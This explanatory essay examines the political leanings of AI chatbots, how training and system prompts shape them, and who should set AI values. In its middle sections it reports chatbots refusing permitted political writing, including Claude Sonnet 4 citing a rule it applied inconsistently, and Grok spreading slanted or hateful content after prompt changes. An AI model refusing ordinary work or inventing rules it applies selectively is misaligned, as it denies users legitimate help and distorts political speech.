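1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

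Suppose raters choose a left-leaning answer about taxes over a right-leaning one 60 percent of the time. The gap between the two answers' scores, *a* − *b*, is then about 0.41. Training rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior. In theory, the best balance between the two multiplies the original odds of the left-leaning answer by e^((*a* − *b*)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the two answers were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the odds become 58 to 1. The model then gives the left-leaning answer 98 percent of the time, although raters chose it only 60 percent of the time.

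*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues, compared models' answers to 1,498 survey questions with those of Americans. Models that had not been trained on human feedback answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models that had been trained on it were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. One of them expressed approval of President Biden more than 99 percent of the time, a uniformity that no large group of people showed. Commercial training has changed much since then, so these results illustrate how human feedback can shift a model's political opinions better than they describe current models.

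### Written principles and refusals

Companies also write down how they want a model to handle politics, and the model sometimes behaves that way. Anthropic says it trains its model Claude to be "politically even-handed," while xAI, the company behind Grok, emphasizes the user's control. In tests from March 2026, Claude models often declined to give a yes-or-no opinion of a political leader, while Grok 4 Fast almost never declined. This suggests that the written principles affect behavior, but outsiders cannot see how each company used them in training.

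These tests come from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online speech, tested ten models on leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticizing the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The others were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The researchers sent every request in English from Australia and collected 13,524 answers.

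The models refused 14 percent of requests for a protest flyer or satirical limerick about the freer places and 34 percent of those about the more repressive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. It sometimes cited a rule against criticizing any political leader, which it had not applied to Trump or Charles. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about the freer places and 30 percent of the others, while Grok 4 Fast refused none at all.

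When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments, so they were not expressing admiration for autocrats. When they refused, they often mentioned local laws or the danger to protesters, although a model's explanation is poor evidence of why it refused. Repressive laws cannot be the whole cause, because Claude Sonnet 4 refused nearly half of the requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech. The models may have learned to treat subjects connected with China as sensitive.

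When a model refuses to write a flyer criticizing a ruler, the ruler benefits whatever the reason for the refusal. A model whose answers favor democracy can therefore still make it slightly harder to criticize a dictator.

### Grok's changing instructions

The best-documented case of an owner adjusting a model's politics is xAI's use of Grok's system prompt. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, promised a "maximally truth-seeking" chatbot free of liberal dogma. Grok answers many questions publicly on his social network, X, so users quickly notice when its answers change.

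The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under each of the system prompts that xAI had used over several months, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok under the May 2025 prompt replied that it could not answer without neutral statistics. In June, Musk complained after a Grok reply to a user described right-wing violence as tending to be deadlier. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect," and its answer in the newspaper's test associated the left with more violent incidents.

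By July 11, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. These results are good evidence that the instructions caused most of the slant but gave xAI only rough control over it.

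On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI said an update had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. But a few days earlier, the company had also deliberately published new instructions for Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact. A phrase like "politically incorrect" does not specify a position on taxes or policing. The model has to infer the rest from the training text in which such phrases appear, which probably includes a good deal of bigotry.

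xAI also had poor control over who could change the prompt. In February 2025, an update briefly kept Grok from naming Musk or Trump as major spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In May, another employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea to the public. After xAI released Grok 4 in July, users saw it searching for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI then told it to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company, The Decoder (2025) reported.

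Grok's politics have kept changing. Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics shifted in Washington. xAI also uses Grok to write an online encyclopedia, Grokipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared its biographies of politicians with Wikipedia's, using software that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's version was further to the right for 89 percent of 572 Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. Across all 98,013 matched biographies, the average shift was close to zero.

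Grokipedia's tilt toward Republicans differed only slightly between races where Musk's political fund had spent heavily and other closely contested races, and the difference could easily have been chance. The tilt therefore looks general rather than tailored to the candidates Musk was paying to support.

### What a model reads before it answers

Chatbots that search the web can also pick up political leanings from their sources. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, instructing each model to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok's search results included posts on X in 41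 percent of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent.

Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access. The web sources clearly mattered, but this test does not show that they created Grok's preference for Republicans, because a model that cannot look up the candidates may have too little information to choose. Grok also chose what to search for, and some requests contained extra instructions that the researchers had not written and could not read.

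OpenAI objected that Convovo had used its developer interface, and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. This is a fair point about the typical user, but Parikh said that simple prompts had got the consumer apps to make largely the same recommendations (Sizov 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*).

### Chinese and American models

Models from different countries describe the same people differently. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages, rather than asking the models for opinions directly. They then showed each model its own descriptions in new conversations and asked it to rate how favorable each description was on a five-point scale.

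American models working in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher, while Chinese models working in Chinese favored Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Google's Gemini was more favorable than other American models to people associated with equality and environmental protection, and Grok was more favorable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority.

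The title claims more than these results can support. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes. A Chinese model could favor Chinese leaders because of its training text, whatever its creators believe. Each model also graded its own writing. The data come from late 2024, when Grok was at version 1.5.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) came closer to separating the effects of training text from those of deliberate restrictions. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the questions, and the other five refused less than 3 percent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

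Asking in English instead of Chinese made much less difference than changing the model's country of origin, which suggests that Chinese text was not the main cause of the gap. The gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence that the Chinese models were not simply worse. Pan and Xu attribute the gap to companies complying with Chinese law, which requires them to restrict political content. The Chinese model that refused least came out before the current rules took effect in August 2023, but its academic origins might also explain the difference.

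Counting only open refusals can miss much of the restriction on political answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) also counted answers that avoid a request without openly refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels. These made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English.

A Chinese model can sound much like an American one on American issues. In June 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported the results of a Washington Post test of six models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, and V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 70 percent. Both models opposed the American death penalty, a position Beijing has no obvious reason to want a model to take. The similarity more likely comes from training on much of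 the same English text.

### Why tests of political slant disagree

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most balanced answers in the Post's test, including arguments from both sides in more than 90 percent of them, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). Yet Vetto, a company that evaluates AI models, ranked it last of five for neutrality. The Post asked single questions and limited answers to 30 words, while Vetto used a simulated user who continued the conversation for 26 to 30 messages. Both results could be right, since a model may start with a balanced answer and become less balanced as the user keeps pressing it.

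Many earlier studies used the Political Compass, an online quiz with 62 statements and no neutral option. Forcing a choice can greatly exaggerate a slight tendency. Suppose a model's free responses are 90 percent balanced, 6 percent left-leaning and 4 percent right-leaning. If a test doesn't allow balanced answers, 60 percent of the model's answers could lean left. If researchers record only its most likely choice on each question, all the recorded answers could lean left.

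*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the reported left slant may be an artifact of forced-choice tests. When a model was given 84 unfinished sentences on political subjects and could continue them freely, it produced balanced surveys of opinion. But *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) also used open-ended answers and still found a slant. It measured which arguments eight models mentioned, put first and developed at length, and all eight were on the libertarian left. On economic subjects, GPT-4o opened with a left-wing point 61 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for Grok 4. Forced choices therefore explain some of the slant in older tests, but probably not all of it.

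The political leanings a model shows also depend on the kind of question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss political questionnaire and then had them vote on real Swiss referendums. Their questionnaire answers were closest to the positions of left-wing parties, but their referendum votes were closest to those of centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. A model's answers may support a general principle even when it votes against a specific law with a cost and a start date.

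Small changes in wording can also change the result:

- **Language:** When Barmettler asked the same question in different languages, GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers 98 percent of the time, but a model from the French company Mistral did so only 50 percent of the time.
- **Direction of the request:** *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election. When a request was worded for or against a proposition, most of the resulting texts took the requested side on at least 97 percent of the propositions.
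- **Order of the options:** Some models favor an option because of its place in the list. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) therefore rearranged the Political Compass answers. Larger models still leaned toward the libertarian left, while weaker ones showed little political preference that the test could detect.

The Swedish study also found that some models tended to agree with the propositions they were given, even though these did not all point in the same political direction. With neutral wording, Grok agreed in most of its answers on 50 issues and DeepSeek did on 38, but no model mostly disagreed on any issue. If a questionnaire contains more left-wing statements than right-wing ones, a model that tends to agree will look left-wing.

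The companies' own tests produce more flattering results. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model scored worse if it gave its own political opinions, covered only one side or dismissed the user's view. OpenAI found 30 percent less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

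In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether a model helps both political sides equally well. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and one for an essay defending a Republican policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic used one of its own models to grade the responses, as OpenAI did in its own test, although Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mostly agreed with its grader.

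These tests define neutrality in different ways. A model that writes equally good essays for both parties would do well on Anthropic's test, but the Post would still count its 30-word answer as slanted if it used only left-wing arguments. Westwood and his colleagues measured how answers look to readers by asking Americans of both parties to judge them, and most of the answers looked left-leaning. A moderate left slant on American issues has appeared in enough kinds of tests to be real for many models, but a figure such as 80 percent applies only to the test that produced it.

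### Whether training for truth pushes models left

Some people on the left are drawn to the explanation that training a model to be accurate moves its answers toward their views. This revives the old hope that a property of the machine will determine its politics. Musk expects the opposite, that a truth-seeking model will contradict much of what the left believes.

Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT tested the idea in 2024. They trained models to score statements for truth, using datasets of mostly nonpolitical facts. They then had the models score thousands of pairs of political statements, each pair containing a left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same subject. The left-wing statements scored higher on average, and the gap tended to be bigger in larger models. The researchers looked for political content in the truth datasets and found too little to explain the result.

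The gap depended heavily on the subject. It was large for climate, where the facts count against a position more common on the right. But it was also large for labor unions, and no fact establishes that unions are good. On taxes and the death penalty, the gap was small or reversed. The models had also been pretrained before the researchers taught them to recognize truth, so they could already have associated the style of left-wing statements with reliable writing.

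Many of the positions in the Post's test also depend on more than facts. GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and government-run national health insurance. Accurate figures can show what such policies would cost, but not whether they would be worth it. Accurate answers do not always favor the left either, since most economists doubt that rent control makes housing more affordable overall.

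Training text explains the slant at least as well. In a July 2025 post quoted by Maginative, Musk blamed the internet, which he said contains far more left-wing than right-wing writing. Research partly supports him. According to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), Ceron and colleagues classified the political content of English training data in 2025 and found that most of it leaned left. If so, a more accurate model could keep much of its slant because its sources have one.

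### Whether capable models converge on the same values

A broader claim is that models develop values of their own as they become more capable, and that these values grow more alike. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described about 500 possible events and asked models to choose the better of two, over and over. If a model's choices are consistent, the researchers can give each event a utility, a number for how much the model favors it. They treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that the chance of choosing event A over event B is

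Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses A about 84 percent of the time.

More capable models made more consistent choices and had more similar utilities. On policy questions, the models clustered on the left. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, a valuation no developer would have intended.

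The main criticism is that the experiment forced models to choose between two options. When Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell repeated part of it in 2025 and let GPT-4o answer that both options were equally good, the model mostly treated lives in different countries as equal. This weakens the claim about Japanese and American lives more than the finding that large models resemble one another. But the resemblance does not show that models discover values for themselves. Companies train them on overlapping text and use similar methods to make them helpful, which would also make their choices alike.

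In Convovo's test of voting recommendations, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed in fewer than one race in ten, though both are far more capable than the models Mazeika and colleagues studied. This is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems, because Grok relied heavily on its searches and may have been following hidden instructions. The two models could therefore have learned similar values in training and still given opposite advice. Even if training gave every model the same values, an owner could change its model's answers through its instructions and sources.

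## Who should choose an AI system's values

A chatbot's owner can change its politics in minutes by rewriting its instructions, as xAI did with Grok. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should have this power. Some would give it to a particular person or institution. Others appeal to neutrality, a training method or the AI's own judgment, which leaves it unclear who would be choosing.

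### Governments that prescribe values

China's government openly claims the power to choose an AI system's values. Its rules, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values." The Communist Party's official list has twelve, including democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law. A liberal could accept most of the list, so it matters more that the Party decides what the words mean.

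A technical standard from February 2024 turned the rules into tests. A company needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. A company therefore can't comply by having its model refuse all questions about China. Before launch, services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator.

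The best argument for this approach is that a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people affects public life, and a government can hold every company to the same rule. Democracies also restrict some speech. Germany bans Holocaust denial, for example, but Germans can challenge a ban in an independent court and vote out the legislators who passed it. In China, the Communist Party decides what chatbots may say and also oversees the officials they might criticize.

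### Governments that demand neutrality

President Trump took a different approach in July 2025 with an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It does not cover private sales, where it says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work. The requirement is easy to defend, because taxpayers of every party pay for the software, and an official who uses it to summarize letters from the public should not get a partisan summary.

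The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies their instructions that December. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that suppliers must not intentionally build political judgments into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company could apparently still tell its model to favor free markets, as long as it disclosed the instruction. A model that leaned left because of its training text might also pass, since the slant was unintended. The guidance is therefore better suited to preventing secret instructions than to making answers balanced.

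Enforcement may be weak as well. Hickok (2026) objects that suppliers can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

A more basic problem is that somebody has to decide what counts as neutral, though the word suggests otherwise. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, and it complains only about models that leaned left. One refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. That complaint is fair, since treating races differently is hard to call neutral. But Trump said when he signed the order that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). This gives suppliers a reason to worry more about offending the right than the left. Brookings asks what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice,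 and whether a model could still oppose discrimination. Federal officials will answer that question whenever they accept or reject a product.

### Companies that write the rules

AI companies currently make most of the decisions about their systems' values. Anthropic calls its written principles for Claude a constitution. It based the 2023 version partly on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026, it published a much longer version that explains the reasons for the principles and relies more on Claude's judgment. In that version, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, seize power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

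OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024, which ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. A bank can therefore keep its chatbot from discussing elections even if a customer asks, but neither the bank nor the customer can override OpenAI's most basic rules.

Companies know their models best and can correct mistakes quickly. Publishing the rules they set for their models helps outsiders tell a fault from a policy. If a model refuses to criticize one party's leaders but the company's rules call for equal treatment, critics can cite those rules as evidence that the refusal is a fault.

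The main objection is that the people who write these documents are unelected and can rewrite them whenever they like. Even Claude's refusal to help Anthropic seize power depends on Anthropic continuing to train it that way. Written principles also conflict, for instance when an honest answer would be unkind. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that somebody had to combine people's views to write a constitution, and somebody must use discretion when its principles conflict. Anthropic is named as the author of its constitution, but it leaves much of that discretion to Claude.

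### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI system. The participants, chosen to resemble the adult population, used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so the average person voted on fewer than 40 statements.

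About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two were about equally capable and had similar political leanings, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

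The organizers' way of choosing statements also influenced the result. The software sorted people into two groups by how they voted, and the organizers favored statements that both groups supported. The software measured this shared support by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement, so a statement could rank above a more popular one. Suppose the groups are the same size, and 99 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other support one statement, while 65 percent of each group support another. The first statement has more supporters overall (69.5 percent against 65) but a lower score (0.99 × 0.40, or about 0.40, against 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42).

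Using only statements that the groups agree on keeps one side from imposing its views on the other, but it also removes most of the political questions. Statements that put the common good above individual rights, or individual liberty above collective welfare, were left out because they divided the groups. A model trained on the remaining statements still has to answer questions about taxes and gun laws, and it will base those answers on something other than the agreed statements.

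OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with public input. In August 2025 it reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they did not, OpenAI drafted changes to the spec, then adopted some and put off or rejected others.

Consultation gave the public some influence, but the company chose the questions and the method of counting, and could ignore the result. This control was a greater weakness than sample size, since a random sample of 1,000 people is large enough to estimate a country's opinion on a yes-or-no question to within about three percentage points.

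### Why combining preferences is a political choice

Even a company that promised to obey the public would have to choose a way of counting. Suppose 100 people rank three possible answers to a question about taxes. Sixty rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, by 60 to 40. Now give each answer two points for every first place, one for every second place and none for last place:

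- **A:** 60 × 2 = 120
- **B:** 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140
- **C:** 40 × 1 = 40

B wins the points count, which gives everyone their first or second choice. Majority rule gives 60 people their favorite answer and 40 people their least favorite, and arithmetic can't show which method is fairer.

Developers make this choice too, often without intending to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference training can rank answers exactly as the points count, known as the Borda count, does. The scores that best fit the raters' choices rank answers by how often each would beat another answer picked at random. In the example, A beats either rival 60 percent of the time. B beats A only 40 percent of the time but always beats C, so B averages 70 percent and ranks above A.

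If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A. These scores predict that 58 percent of raters would choose B over A, but 60 percent actually chose A. If a model starts out equally likely to give either answer, later training with the same weak penalty as before (β = 0.1) would make it about 21 times as likely to give B as A.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a score for each answer that does not depend on the other answers, so real training will match the points count only roughly. Developers also often simplify the data before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, many well-known systems record only which answer the majority preferred in each pair and discard the size of the majority. A then wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. An engineer may therefore change the winner while thinking of this step as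 tidying the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result that training also follows the majority if only one rater judges each comparison.

The choice of candidate answers also matters. Without C, A would win the points count by 60 to 40. Including C makes B the winner, even though everyone thinks C is worse than B. C could even be a clumsy rewording of B, and language models produce many such near-copies. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier work that reduces this problem by giving comparisons different weights. The developer would still have to decide that near-copies should not count.

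Raters who understand the method could also manipulate it. If the 60 people who prefer A pretended to like B least, A would win with its 120 points, while C would have 100 and B would fall to 80. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences this way. Paid raters who see one pair at a time would find it hard to coordinate, but an organized group voting in a public consultation might manage it.

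Rankings also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 users each lose one unit of satisfaction from reading about it, while 20 poorer users each gain 20. Mentioning the grant adds 320 units overall, but 80 of the 100 users would rank an answer without it higher. Giving more weight to strong feelings would help the poorer students, but it would also give fanatics more influence.

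In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how much satisfaction training can lose this way. They describe standard training as serving a single "mythical" user who best explains everyone's choices. To measure the loss, they divided the highest average satisfaction any allowed model could achieve by the average the trained model achieves, so figures of 0.8 and 0.2 would give a ratio of 4. In the worst cases, the ratio for standard training grows exponentially as raters' choices become more sensitive to differences in satisfaction. The ratio grows only in proportion to that sensitivity under an alternative called Nash learning, which looks for answers that no rival would beat in direct comparisons. In the tax example, Nash learning would choose A. These are worst-case results, so they do not show how badly today's chatbots serve people.

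No counting method avoids all these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no way of combining rankings always meets a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the choice between A and B should not depend on how people rank C, and the points count violates it. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies his theorem to preference training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every training method of this kind contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers thought about it.

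### Letting users and countries choose

Many of these conflicts would disappear if people didn't all have to use an AI system with the same values. A socialist and a libertarian can read different newspapers, and could also use different chatbots. Users can already give a chatbot standing instructions about its tone and point of view, within limits set by the company. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, allow much larger changes. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Its experts had identified about 300 sensitive topics for the retraining.

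Countries can build their own models too. Swiss public universities released an open model called Apertus in September 2025, along with details of its training data. But a national model reflects citizens' values only if citizens have some say over it; otherwise, the government chooses the model's values.

The main objection to individual choice is that people may pick a chatbot that always agrees with them. Those who want help with a crime can also choose a model that will provide it. Many people keep the settings they are given, so whoever sets the defaults still has a great deal of influence.

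People also care about what other people's chatbots do. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that no method of making group decisions can always both let at least two people each decide a personal matter and follow any preference that everyone shares. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* also applies this result to AI. Sen's original example was about who should read a racy novel, but the same problem arises with an uncensored chatbot that only one of two neighbors can use. Clara would prefer that nobody use it, but would rather use it herself than let Tom. Tom would most like Clara to use it, because he thinks she is a prude, but would rather use it himself than see it go unused. If each decides whether to use it, Clara declines and Tom accepts, even though both would have preferred Clara to be the user. Most liberals would let the two choices stand, but putting personal freedom ahead of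 a shared preference is a political judgment.

Lavi (2025) takes individual choice furthest in *One Person, One Bot*, which proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that votes on each law according to that citizen's views. Citizens could cast their own votes whenever they liked, but they would not have to read thousands of pages of legislation. The system would still need a counting rule, because delegates would disagree whenever the citizens they represent do. Lavi calls the proposal almost paradoxical because building the system would take central organization, and therefore leaders willing to create it and then give up their power.

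### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over military uses of Claude led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of military contracts. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

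The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials and the law should govern how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Anthropic's best argument is that a company may refuse to sell its product for uses it considers dangerous, especially if the law does not yet address what AI makes possible. The government could have respected that refusal by buying from someone else. Instead, the designation threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

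The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

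That reasoning could apply to any company that updates its models, even one that places no limits on military use. It also explains why a buyer might care more about who controls a model than about the opinions it expresses, and why the same dispute would have arisen even if Claude were perfectly neutral.

### Thiel's charge about the 2028 election

At the Aspen Ideas Festival on June 30, 2026, Peter Thiel accused the same company, Anthropic, of having too much political power. CNN covered his appearance in Walters (2026), *Peter Thiel in Aspen*. The Gateway Pundit, a partisan right-wing site, quoted him as calling Anthropic a "woke liberal company" that could "rig the elections in 2028" for the Democrats. He thought its models could outwit any attempt by Elon Musk to resist through X, according to Kew (2026), *Billionaire Tech Mogul Peter Thiel Warns Woke AI Company Anthropic Could Rig*.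 Anthropic declined to comment and referred reporters to an earlier post about elections and political bias. Thiel offered no evidence, according to *Peter Thiel Called the Pope a Communist. He Also Came for Anthropic*, in the newsletter developia.

When Thiel said in 2018 that AI is communist, he treated central control as a tendency of the technology. In his new charge, he at least identifies someone who would make the decisions, but he does not explain how the rigging would work. If he meant slanted answers to voters, researchers can test for them before the election by asking Claude the same questions about both parties' candidates. They should also test Musk's chatbot, since Convovo found that it usually recommended Republicans in the 2026 midterms. If Thiel meant hacking or secret manipulation, testing Claude's political opinions would show very little.

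His suspicion is still a reasonable objection to letting companies choose an AI system's values. Someone who distrusts Anthropic has little reason to believe its promise of fairness, so outsiders need to be able to check whether Anthropic keeps it.

### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued over whether people should eventually let AI systems much more intelligent than humans make important decisions. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. They argued that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths. If AI also became better than people at preventing disasters and curing diseases, refusing to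 rely on it could look equally irresponsible.

Mills also cited past remarks in which Dario Amodei said he wanted to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In his 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea," according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

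Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes." He complained that the Axios report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning. He argued that their companies were automating the same kinds of work. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its report.

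Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to apply to many public decisions. People can agree on whether a machine drives better than they do because nearly everyone wants fewer car crashes, but they disagree about how to distribute an economy's resources. An AI can be "better" at that only after somebody has decided how much equality, growth and reward for effort each count, just as a Soviet planner had to decide how much weight to give bread and cloth. Even if the AI made that decision, it would be applying values that people had trained into it.

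The executives who call for human control also leave open which humans should have it. A dictator who commanded obedient AI would be a human in control. Amodei's appeal to democratic processes is more specific, but it does not settle which country's voters would decide about a system used around the world, or how they could overrule the company that runs it.
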